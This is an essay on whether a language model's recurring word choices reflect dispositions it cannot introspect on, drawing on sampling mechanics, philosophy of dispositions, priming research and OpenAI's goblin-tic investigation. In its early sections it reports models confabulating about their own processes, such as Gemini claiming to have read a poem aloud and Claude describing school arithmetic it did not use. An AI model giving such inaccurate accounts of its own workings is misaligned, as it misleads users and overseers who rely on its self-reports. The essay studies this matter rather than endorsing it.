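# Whether a language model's word choices reveal dispositions it cannot introspect on

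## How a model comes to write "walk" rather than "move"

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, and a much simpler procedure then picks one. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, and people who read much of their output soon notice favourite words. A favourite word might be an accident of style, or it might point to a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. If it does point to a disposition, we would want to know whether the model can report it by introspection. Such a report would have to match what the model does and come from the same internal state as the behaviour.

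Suppose a model keeps writing "walk" where "move" would do just as well, and an observer (a human or another model who judges it from its outputs) asks why. The model may answer that "walk" is more concrete and helps the reader picture the scene, or that it does not know. Neither answer includes a way to check it. The example and its numbers are invented, since nobody appears to have published a measurement of this pair.

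Real models also give tidy reasons like this one. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said that while revising it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it cannot do. With some charity, other steps can be matched to something real. For instance, once the opening lines rhymed, their rhyme did help produce the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan still think it far more likely that the model was imitating how people describe writing poems. That seems right, but it leaves open what a true description would have looked like. To answer that, we need to know how a model comes to write a word.

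### From scores to a word

The model works with tokens, which are the entries of a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. Common words such as "walk" and "move" usually have a token each, so a choice between the words comes down to a choice between two entries. At each step the model computes one number for every entry. These numbers are the logits, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes as the model's raw predictions. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results. Write C for the context, meaning everything that stands before the gap, and z for a logit. Then

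P(walk | C) = exp(z(walk)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again with a context one token longer.

The network only assigns "walk" a probability, and a random draw then selects the word. Some of the occurrences that puzzle an observer are draws that could have produced "move" instead, and nothing further explains why "walk" appeared on those occasions.

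The sampler's temperature, T, matters a good deal here because it divides every logit before the softmax. Suppose the logit of "walk" is 1.1 higher than that of "move". At T = 1, the odds between the two words are exp(1.1), or about 3 to 1. At T = 0.5, the gap doubles to 2.2 and the odds become exp(2.2), or about 9 to 1. At T = 2, the odds shrink to about 1.7 to 1. So when the choice is between these two words, the same network may write "walk" three times in four or nine times in ten, depending on the temperature set in the request.

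### Where the scores come from

The model computes the logits from the context through a long chain of arithmetic. The fixed numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights, which are set during training. No programmer writes a rule about "walk". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the company's Claude models, says that models learn their own strategies during training and that these are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

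Training usually begins with pretraining. An algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. If people write "began to walk toward" three times as often as "began to move toward", the model's odds in that context will drift toward 3 to 1. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any kind of text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the same procedure on a much smaller set of texts they choose, often sample conversations with a helpful assistant. The wording of those conversations also affects which words the model uses.

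In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, instead of giving the model text to copy. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their marks, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual version also penalizes the language model, with strength β, for diverging from the earlier model. At the exact optimum, the log odds between two answers that differ in a single word shift by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Real training runs only approach the optimum, but the formula gives a sense of scale. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.11 for the answer with "walk" would move the odds in its favor from even to 3 to 1, even if the people who compared the answers never noticed the word.

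### Measuring the preference

The natural measure of a leaning toward one word is the difference between two log probabilities:

word preference = log P(walk | C) − log P(move | C).

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used this quantity to compare models' preferences between pairs of candidate words after a given opening with the models' own answers about which word fits better. Suppose that after "When the rain stopped they began to", a model gives "walk" a probability of 0.30 and "move" 0.10. In natural logarithms, the preference for "walk" is −1.20 − (−2.30) = 1.10. A value of zero would mean that the two words were equally likely, and a negative value that "move" was more likely. The softmax divides the two words' exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels in the subtraction, so at T = 1 the preference equals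 the difference between the two logits. It does not depend on how much probability goes to other words.

The number applies to only one context. After "The chess player decided to", the same model will presumably favor "move" heavily, and rightly. A word habit is a preference that holds across many contexts and is stronger than expected from some stated baseline, such as human text or an earlier model. If human writers also put "walk" three times as often in those places, the model's preference for "walk" is not a habit. Open models make the comparison with an earlier stage fairly easy, because developers often release both the base model and the instruct version trained from it. Song and his co-authors tested 21 models, including both kinds.

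How much does an observer learn from seeing the word? Consider two hypotheses about the cases in which the model writes one of the pair. On one of them it writes "walk" 75% of the time, on the other it is a coin toss. A single "walk" has probability 0.75 if there is a habit and 0.5 if there is not, so the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the observation should shift the observer's odds, is 1.5. That is next to nothing. Fifteen "walks" in twenty give

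(0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 13.7,

or about 14 to 1 in favour of the habit. An observer who started at even odds would now be about 93% confident. One who thought at the outset that only one such pair in twenty shows a habit would still put it below one half. And a fair coin gives fifteen or more heads in twenty about 2% of the time, which is not so rare for somebody who has looked at dozens of word pairs and picked out the striking one.

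The calculation also assumes independent draws. Twenty occurrences in one long story are not independent, because each earlier "walk" is part of the context for the later ones and may well raise their probability. Running the same context afresh many times avoids this problem.

That procedure is also the only one available when the vendor hides the probabilities. Song and his co-authors restricted themselves to open models because most commercial ones do not reveal their logits. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) lists Gemini and Claude among the closed models that did not provide log probabilities at the time, so it estimates a token's probability by its share among repeated samples from one context. If "walk" has a probability of 0.30 and "move" 0.10, about twenty of fifty runs would produce one of the two words, say fifteen "walk" and five "move". The estimated preference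 is then log(15/5), again 1.10, but with a standard error of roughly √(1/15 + 1/5), or 0.52. The data would be consistent with odds anywhere from nearly even to about 8 to 1. Five hundred runs, with 150 "walk" and 50 "move", would narrow the range to between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Fewer samples can be enough for coarser purposes. On the open model OLMo-7B, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports a correlation between estimated and actual probabilities of 0.71 with one sample per context, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. But the test used three million text samples, and a good correlation over that many is weak evidence about the error in any single context. Rare words are even harder to estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a word's probability is much smaller than 1 in n, n samples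 will almost never contain it. An observer who sees no "move" in fifty runs cannot tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, and the estimated log odds are infinite in both cases.

Sampled text, moreover, reflects the sampler as well as the network. If the vendor runs the model at T = 0.5, a logit gap of 1.1 will look like a gap of 2.2. An observer might want to vary the temperature to account for this, but according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any request that changes the temperature from its default, or that changes top_p or top_k, two settings that limit sampling to the most likely tokens. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) also mention a text watermark that output from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack if the request changed one of these settings. This suggests that the watermark is added during sampling, in which case some regularities in the wording would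 come from the watermark and not from anything the model learned about words.

A more serious difficulty is that the observer may not know the context. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning stands before the gap just as the user's request does. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users of that model cannot switch the reasoning off and that by default its text comes back empty. Each run therefore reaches "walk" or "move" by way of a different hidden passage. The share of "walk" over many runs is then an average over all those passages, weighted by how often each occurs:

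P(walk | request) = Σ P(r | request) × P(walk | request, r),

with the sum over possible passages of reasoning r. This is still a fact about the model, and for many purposes the useful one. It is not a word preference in the strict sense, though. An average share of 75% could come from a steady leaning in every run, or from reasoning that in three runs out of four happened to mention people on foot.

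### What the observer is asking

Someone who asks a model why it wrote "walk" rather than "move" may want a reason, a present cause or a history. A reason is a consideration that favors the word, such as the fact that "walk" specifies that these people went on foot and "move" doesn't. The present cause is whatever in the model's computation on this context pushed the logit of "walk" above that of "move". The history is whatever in training gave the model weights that produce this result.

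The reason, the present cause and the history call for different evidence. Any competent reader can judge the reason by looking at the sentence, and it may be an excellent reason even if nothing in the computation corresponded to it. Finding the present cause requires looking inside the network and preferably altering something there. Tracing the history requires the training data, or versions of the model from before and after a stage of training.

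In one example from Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reason for an answer, its cause and its history all differ. Asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, the model describes the method children learn at school, with the carried 1. That method is a sound reason to believe the answer is 95, but the researchers found that the model had computed it through parallel paths, one of which estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. An answer that presents a reason of this sort as the cause is a confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation of one's own behaviour that is not based on its actual cause.

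The same research shows that the present cause of a word may lie well before the word. Claude had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the network already contained a representation of "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers subtracted that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. A measurement at the gap can therefore miss part of the cause of "walk". The model may have built the sentence so that "walk" would fit, in which case the context already favours the word by the time the model reaches the gap.

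Once these questions are separated, both answers from the opening case may be true. "It is more concrete" may be true as a reason, and "I do not know" may be true about the cause and the history. A model can only guess at the history unless its training data or the conversation includes some description of how its developers trained it, because its weights contain no record of which texts or ratings changed them. The present cause is different, because some of what happened in the computation remains.

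### What the model has to go on

When the question comes later in the same conversation, "walk" is part of the context, and the model can take it into account as any reader could. But the model also has access to intermediate results through attention, the operation by which one position in a text draws on earlier ones. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes how every token leaves two lists of numbers, a key and a value, at each attention layer. A later token computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and takes in the corresponding values in proportion to the match. The program keeps these keys and values in the KV cache, which is separate from the weights, to save time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that without the cache the program would have to recompute the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step.

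The network computed the logits of both "walk" and "move" at the position just before "walk". The cache holds intermediate results from that computation, though a later answer about the word choice won't necessarily use them. It doesn't hold the logits themselves, since keys and values come from what enters each attention layer and the logits appear only after the last one, and it doesn't hold the random draw that selected "walk".

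Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, showed that a model's later answer can draw on results stored in the cache. They gave an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an opening exchange with fixed wording. While the program filled the cache for that exchange, they added a pattern that stands for some concept, such as death or programming, to the model's activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text). They then removed the pattern and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The words of the conversation were the same with and without the pattern, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how information flows through the cache, but only from 0.2% to 0.3% without any document. How much the stored results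 affect the answer therefore depends heavily on the prompt. The pattern was also a strong disturbance across the middle third of the network's layers, and a mild leaning toward "walk" would be far fainter.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) explains that adding a token at the end of a text leaves the internal states of all earlier tokens unchanged. The states therefore depend only on the weights and the preceding tokens. Anyone who has the weights and the complete transcript can run the model over it and recover the stored results, apart from rounding, except where there was a deliberate injection, which leaves no mark in the transcript. This requires the weights, so an observer who has only the words cannot do it.

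Whether the transcript is complete matters a great deal. The model in *MEMENTO* (2026) reasons in blocks and writes a short summary of each, after which it can no longer attend to the block itself. But it computes the summary's keys and values while it can still attend to the block. When the researchers discarded these and computed new ones from the prompt and the summaries alone, accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, dropped from 66.1% to 50.8%. The words of the summaries were the same, so the original keys and values had evidently carried something from the blocks that the words did not.

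A user might paste "they began to walk toward the station" into a fresh conversation and ask the model that wrote it why it chose "walk". The model computes states for the sentence again, but this time the sentence is a quotation in a user's message, without the request and paragraphs that originally came before it. The intermediate results that led to "walk" are gone, so the model has only the text, as any other reader does, and the same weights. Those weights give it the same leanings as before, but having them doesn't mean the model can report them.

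Something similar can happen within a single conversation if the word came after reasoning. Anthropic's *context windows* describes a setup in which the service strips earlier reasoning before the next turn. Anthropic's support pages describe another, in which users send the reasoning back with each exchange but can choose to drop it, so that the model doesn't see it. A model may therefore have to explain a word without the reasoning that led to it, and with stored states that the program recomputed without that reasoning.

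Temperature affects a model's word choices but leaves no trace except in the text. It is applied to the logits after the network has computed them, and Comșa and Shanahan note that the model has no direct access to its value. The model can only estimate it by judging whether the text it has written seems orderly or wild. They are willing to count a correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affects the text, which in turn affects the model's report.

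Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone else could read the same text. They asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then to judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a further test, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it for them, and none of the judgments beat chance. The objection looks sound here, because a model that explains "walk" from the text alone has no advantage over another model reading the same text. Only the stored results from the position before the word could give it one, and only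 about which words the network favored, since the random draw left no record except the word itself.

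## When a habit with words is a sign of something else

Suppose an observer measures carefully and finds that a model prefers "walk" to "move" in many new contexts, by more than human writers do. In one sense the word does reveal a disposition, since the model is disposed to write "walk". But people who notice a favourite word suspect that it is a sign of something else, and to say what that could be, we need to define a disposition more carefully.

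### What it takes to have a disposition

Fragility is the standard example of a disposition. A fragile glass can stand on a shelf for a century without breaking, so its fragility depends on what would happen if it were struck. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s. For a language model, the stimulus would be a context with a gap in it and the response would be the word "walk".

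Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, holds that C. B. Martin refuted this definition. Martin's counterexample is a device called the electro-fink. When attached to a dead wire, it makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct electricity on contact, so it counts as live under the definition, although it is dead until a conductor touches it. The device can also run in reverse and make a live wire go dead on contact, in which case the live wire wrongly counts as dead. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if testing for it would make it vanish.

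In other counterexamples, the object keeps its disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits Johnston and Bird with the case of a glass in protective packing. The glass would survive a blow, but it keeps the structure that makes it fragile, so the packing only masks its fragility. An object can also break when struck without being fragile. Lewis describes a man who hates styrofoam so much that he tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. It would be misleading at best to call the dish fragile.

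Word habits can mislead an observer in the same ways. A developer's standing instruction to avoid "walk" would mask the habit without changing the weights. A prompt that already contains "walk" ten times may lead a model with no particular leaning toward the word to use it again, much as the dish breaks without being fragile. Suppose the observer asks for another paragraph "to see whether you do it again", and the model writes "move". The missing word doesn't show that there was no habit. If the habit belongs to the weights, which no request can alter, the request has masked it. If it belongs to the model as it runs in this conversation, the habit looks finkish, because the request altered the model's stored states.

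Lewis's own definition is roughly that a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property B, the "causal basis", such that if the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, objects that this handles finks but not masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still does not break. Lewis suspected that masks only require a fuller description of the stimulus. One can define a poison as something that kills when taken without its antidote, and likewise say that a model is disposed to write "walk" when no instruction forbids it.

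He also remarks that different fragile things may have different causal bases. Similarly, counting words wouldn't distinguish between two models that both write "walk" three times out of four, one because the word was common in its training text and the other because it represents every traveller as being on foot.

A tendency to use a particular word comes in degrees, as fragility does. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Manley and Wasserman that fits this better than a yes-or-no conditional. On their proposal, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. Critics reply that nobody knows how to weigh infinitely many possible cases against each other. With a language model, an observer can at least fix a list of prompts and count how often the word appears, but a different list may give a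 different proportion.

### A tendency, a style or a further state

"The model has a thing about 'walk'" could mean that the model tends to write "walk" where "move" would do. Repeated sampling is enough to establish this, but a tendency in this sense explains nothing beyond the samples.

A model's preference for "walk" over "move" could also come from a general preference for specific verbs, in which case it would also favour "grip" over "hold" and "whisper" over "say". Or the word might be one sign of a further attitude or picture of the situation. For instance, the model might represent whoever it writes about as having a body. Then it would also mention their legs, let them get tired and have them climb stairs, perhaps even in passages that contain neither "walk" nor "move".

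Philosophers call a disposition multi-track if it has several kinds of stimulus and response. Fragility is the usual example, because striking, twisting or shaking a fragile thing may break it. The tendency to write "walk" has a single track. A policy of style has many, but all of them concern wording. A further state also has tracks in what the text asserts or what the model does, so it is worth asking whether the model can introspect on it. A model that failed to report a mere tendency or style would be like a writer who has never noticed how often he uses semicolons.

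### What "walk" adds to "move"

"Walk" means to move in steps at an ordinary pace, and it usually implies legs, but things can also move by rolling, sliding or falling. Both words fit only where somebody is on foot or where the text leaves open how they travel.

Human speakers face the same choice, and Levelt (1993), in *Lexical Access in Speech Production*, argued that no published theory explained how they make it. Every bear is an animal, so whenever "bear" fits what a speaker means, the more general word "animal", which Levelt calls a hyperonym, fits too. If speakers retrieved every word whose conditions the intended concept meets, they would retrieve both. Levelt therefore proposed two principles. Under the specificity principle, the speaker selects the most specific word that fits. Under the core principle, each word has a core condition that the concept must satisfy, which stops someone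 who only means "animal" from saying "dog". Bowers (1999), in *Grossberg and colleagues solved the hyperonym problem over a decade ago*, replied to a later version of this theory that existing models had already dealt with an equivalent problem. That dispute is about the mechanism, but this section concerns the pattern that both sides want to explain.

On Levelt's principles, a writer who has people on foot in mind will write "walk", and "move" would need explaining. The baseline rate of "walk" in human text should therefore be high. If the text leaves the manner of movement open, a human who writes "walk" has presumably decided that the people are on foot. This inference is weaker for a language model. Levelt's speaker starts from a concept and looks for a word, but a model may favour "walk" because it was common in similar sentences, whether or not anything in the network represents travel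 on foot.

Word choice also depends on earlier text. Gordon (1999) asked why a speaker who says "I see a chair and a ball to the right of it" picks the specific word "chair" and then calls the same object "it". After "walk", a later "move" may be natural because the reader already knows how the people are travelling. An observer who pools first and later mentions will therefore mix two different choices.

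English also contributes to the habit. As the linguists Leonard Talmy and Dan Slobin pointed out, English tends to put the manner of a movement in the verb and the direction in a word after it, as in "walk out", whereas Spanish tends to put the direction in the verb ("salir", to go out) and often leaves the manner unsaid. So a model that learned from English text should use plenty of manner verbs even without any disposition of its own. If the habit comes from English, it should weaken when the same model writes in Spanish.

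### Five explanations for one word

A model may use "walks" repeatedly just because the word is common and idiomatic. It may have copied the word from earlier in the context, or chosen it to convey that the people are on foot. Training may have left it with a habit unrelated to meaning, as seems to have happened with "delve" and with mentions of goblins. Or the word may come from some other state in the model, such as representing the subject as having a body.

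Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested how much copying can raise a word's probability in 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the experiment closest to our case, the models had to complete sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his", where only 5 to 15% of people give the target word, here "rash". Each of 21 target words fitted four such sentences, with one, three or seven unrelated sentences in between. By the fourth sentence, after the word had completed the other three, its log probability had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 in the base models, which multiplies its probability by about 8 to 62. In the instruct models, the kind that people chat with, the rise was 0.61 to 1.85, or a factor of about 2 to 6. The rise shrank with more sentences in between in the instruct models, but not in the base models.

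People are also more likely to write a word, such as "walk", if they have just read it. In a matched experiment with 38 English speakers, the share who produced the target word rose from 11% with no earlier exposure to 28% after one exposure and 42% after three.

Ren and Wang's other experiment, in which models sorted nouns into living and nonliving, shows larger effects but is less relevant. Each noun came back three times with the model's earlier answers still in view. When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, only about 15% of the effect remained in the base models, so most of it came from the answers rather than the repeated noun.

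Context can also pass on a pattern without passing on a particular word. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven base models finish sentences such as "The student sent the". The models used the construction "sent the book to the man" in 7 to 10% of completions with no context, and in 24 to 31% after an unrelated sentence with that construction. The rarer "sent the man the book" went from 1–4% to 7–12%. Completions that repeated the construction also tended to reuse more words from the earlier sentence. An automatic classifier labelled the completions. A smaller sample that the researchers labelled by hand gave weaker support, since for unrelated sentences the increase over no context was reliable in only one of three models, and only for the more common construction. The study doesn't test a choice between verbs, but it makes it plausible that a paragraph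 full of "strolled" and "hurried" would favour another manner verb, even if "walk" had not yet appeared.

Starting each trial in a fresh context rules out the model's own earlier text as a source. An observer could separate the remaining explanations by changing the subject of the sentence to a robot on wheels, a wheelchair user or a computer program, and checking whether the text that follows mentions legs or tiredness. Nobody appears to have run this test on "walk" and "move", so the predictions below are only what each explanation would lead us to expect.

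| Explanation | When the subject changes | In the text that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency and idiom | "Walk" follows human usage for each subject | Legs and tiredness about as often as in human text |
| Copying | "Walk" persists if it occurs earlier, and fades in a fresh context | No more legs or tiredness than the word itself brings in |
| Extra meaning | "Walk" gives way when the subject does not go on foot | Legs only where the subject has them |
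| Trained habit | "Walk" spreads to subjects it does not suit, more than in the base model | No more legs or tiredness than the word itself brings in |
| Picturing a body | "Walk" may spread to the robot and the program | Legs or tiredness even where the observer has put "move" in the gap |

Programmers say that a program walks a directory tree, so "walk" with a program may just be idiom. Some wheelchair users say that they are going for a walk, and the human baseline has to allow for that. The wheelchair user is also the only one of the three subjects with a human body. A model that represents bodies accurately might drop "walk" for this subject and mention tired arms, while one that only associates people with walking might keep the word and add sore feet.

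The entry about putting "move" in the gap matters most. Suppose, with invented figures, that tiredness comes up in 20% of continuations after "walk" and 4% after "move". The word alone could produce that difference, since tired feet belong in a story about walking. To test this, the observer should write "move" into every context and compare the contexts where the model had strongly favoured "walk" with the rest. If tiredness still comes up in 12% of the contexts that favoured "walk" and 4% of the others, the word "walk" cannot be the cause, because it no longer appears. The contexts themselves might be the cause, since a long road suggests both walking and tired feet to any writer. Only a comparison with human text or an earlier model on the same contexts would show whether this model adds something.

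### "For anyone not familiar"

*Ghost evaluators in the weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a user's conversation with Claude about *Unsong*, a novel by Scott Alexander. The user had brought up the book and obviously knew it, but Claude still put "for anyone not familiar" before explaining the reference. The user had noticed something similar once before and suggests that the habit comes from training, where the people or models that rate answers may not know the topic or see the whole conversation. An aside that explains an obscure reference would help these raters, so training might reward it even though it is of no use to the user.

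Two occurrences that somebody remembered because they were odd don't yet establish a tendency, since they are very weak evidence of how often the phrase appears. A stylistic policy is easy to believe in, since an assistant may well explain obscure references routinely. The title further suggests that an evaluator is somehow still present in the weights, but the hypothesis itself is about the model's history. Evaluators could have caused the phrase during training without the model now representing any reader other than the user, just as a person may keep lowering his voice in libraries long after forgetting the librarian who taught him to.

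The model could also have learned the phrase from pretraining alone. People write "for anyone not familiar" in forum posts and reviews, where they address a mixed audience, and an obscure novel is the sort of topic that calls for it. In that case, a base model should use the phrase about as often in the same place. A higher rate in the trained model would point to later training, though not to evaluators in particular. To show that the model imagines another reader, the observer would need signs other than the phrase. The model might define terms that the user had just used correctly, or refer to the user in the third person, and it might stop doing so when told that nobody else will read the answer. The post reports none of this, but it presents the idea as a hypothesis and asks whether others have seen similar patterns. One commenter reported that the model always assumed a safety experiment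 was under way, even in a new conversation. That assumption is closer to a picture of the situation than a stray phrase is, but the report is one person's recollection, and a reply suggested that the model was probably drawing on its memory of earlier conversations.

### Whose disposition it is

Lewis insists that dispositions depend on a thing's intrinsic properties. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. The same applies to a network if "walk" keeps turning up because of the sampler, or because a developer gave the network a hidden instruction to use vivid verbs.

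Suppose the network itself is responsible for a word habit. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity would have a language model's mental states, if it has any. The candidates include the model as defined by its weights, the hardware that runs it, and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). They add two that involve the persona, the character the model speaks as. A word habit requires much less than a mind, and the hardware is easy to rule out as its source because the same weights give the same probabilities on any machine, apart from rounding. The remaining candidates are the weights, the persona and the text so far.

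An observer can test how much the text contributes to the word choice by giving the same transcript to a different model. If that model favours "walk" just as strongly, there is little reason to think the first model has a disposition of its own.

It is harder to tell whether a habit comes from the model's weights or its persona. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an account in which pretraining teaches a model a range of personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a preference for the word "walk" might belong to the Assistant and disappear when the model writes as a sea captain, or it might appear in every character the model plays.

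Evidence about preferences between tasks suggests that the truth may be mixed. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. While each model spoke as the Assistant, they found a direction in its activations that predicted its choices, then tested that direction on other personas. The evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), so a direction that only tracked the Assistant's preferences should have predicted them badly, but the direction's predictions correlated with them at +0.24. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, adding the direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other moved the share of choices for a given task from about 5% to about 95% across six personas.

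So the personas seem to share some machinery for preferring things, though they prefer different things. A correlation of 0.24 is weak, and choosing a task is different from choosing a word. But the result counts against assuming that a preference must belong either to the weights or to the persona. A persona's habit is also a disposition of the weights to write "walk" in contexts that call up that persona. An observer can establish how wide that range of contexts is, but would have to measure the preference under several characters and in the base model.

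### The argument to test

The suspicion that a word might reveal something its writer cannot introspect on now comes to this:

1. The model's preference for "walk" over "move" is stable across fresh contexts.
2. Neither the language nor the context explains it.
3. Its cause also drives other behaviour.
4. The model cannot report that cause.
5. It fails because it has no access to the cause, and not because of its training, the wording of the question or an unwillingness to answer.

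Therefore, the word reveals a disposition that the model cannot introspect on.

The conclusion seems to follow from the premises, so any problem must be in the premises. One can object to the premise that the preference is stable, because a preference is only ever stable over some set of prompts and personas, and the observer chose the set. The premise that language and context don't explain the preference needs a baseline, and novels, manuals and chat logs would each give a different one. An observer who wants to find a habit can probably find a baseline that produces it.

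A model's word choice and its behaviour can be correlated without having a common cause. Once the model has written a word, the word becomes part of the context and affects everything the model writes next, so it may itself cause the behaviour. Even if a word choice predicts behaviour in a separate conversation, the two may not share a cause, because training may have instilled each independently.

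One bad answer to one question doesn't establish that the model can't report the cause. A good answer wouldn't show that it can, either, if the model only guessed the cause from its own text, as any reader might.

The hardest premise to defend is that the model cannot introspect on the disposition. A model that answers "I do not know" when asked why it favors a word may have learned to disclaim knowledge of itself, or it may take "why" as a request for a reason when the observer wants a cause. Researchers could train the model to report some of its habits and then ask about others. If it succeeded, it would have access after training, but the training might have created that access rather than revealed it. Failure would not rule out access, since more training or a better question might still have worked.

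## Two word habits traced to training

We can't tell what a model's failure to explain a word habit means unless we know what caused the habit. For most habits, nobody outside the developer knows the cause, because companies rarely publish how they trained their models. Two habits are partial exceptions. OpenAI traced the spread of "goblin" and "gremlin" in its models to a particular reward, and two researchers at Florida State University tested whether human feedback could account for the use of words like "delve".

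### Goblins and gremlins

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare, and the rise did not seem alarming at the time.

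The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. Users could choose a personality, and each had its own system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). The Nerdy prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)). OpenAI reasoned that a fashion from the internet would have spread more evenly.

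A prompt that asks for whimsy will produce some mentions of goblins. But mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so the researchers suspected that training was amplifying them. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

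This is good circumstantial evidence, but not an experiment. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, and it reports no training run repeated without the reward. Answers with goblins are probably also more playful in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the reward favored the word itself or the tone it tends to occur in. OpenAI's summary is consistent with both, since it describes a playful style that was rewarded and some examples of that style that happened to contain the tic.

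### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the creatures also appeared without it. To find out whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

Training would produce roughly equal relative growth if it raised the logit of "goblin" by the same amount in every context. For a rare word, adding d to the logit multiplies the probability by about exp(d), whatever the starting rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at some point in a Nerdy answer and 1 in 100,000 at a similar point in an ordinary one. Raising its logit by 1.1 would triple both probabilities, though the word would still be very rare in ordinary answers.

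Figures from actual use look less uniform. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions of "goblin" rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. For the default personality, PC Gamer reports a rise but the blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports a slight fall, so that figure is best left aside. A uniform boost to one logit could not produce these differences on its own. The differences don't refute the transfer, because the two models differ in more than one reward and people who choose Professional presumably ask about other things. Still, the habit evidently depends on how much the prompt encourages playfulness.

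OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the models' own answers were reused in training. The reward made creature words more frequent in the answers that the model produced during training. Some of those answers then served as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words even more likely. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The researchers also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which they classed as tics too, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

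OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after the personality was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to talk about such creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* notes that the instruction appeared twice.

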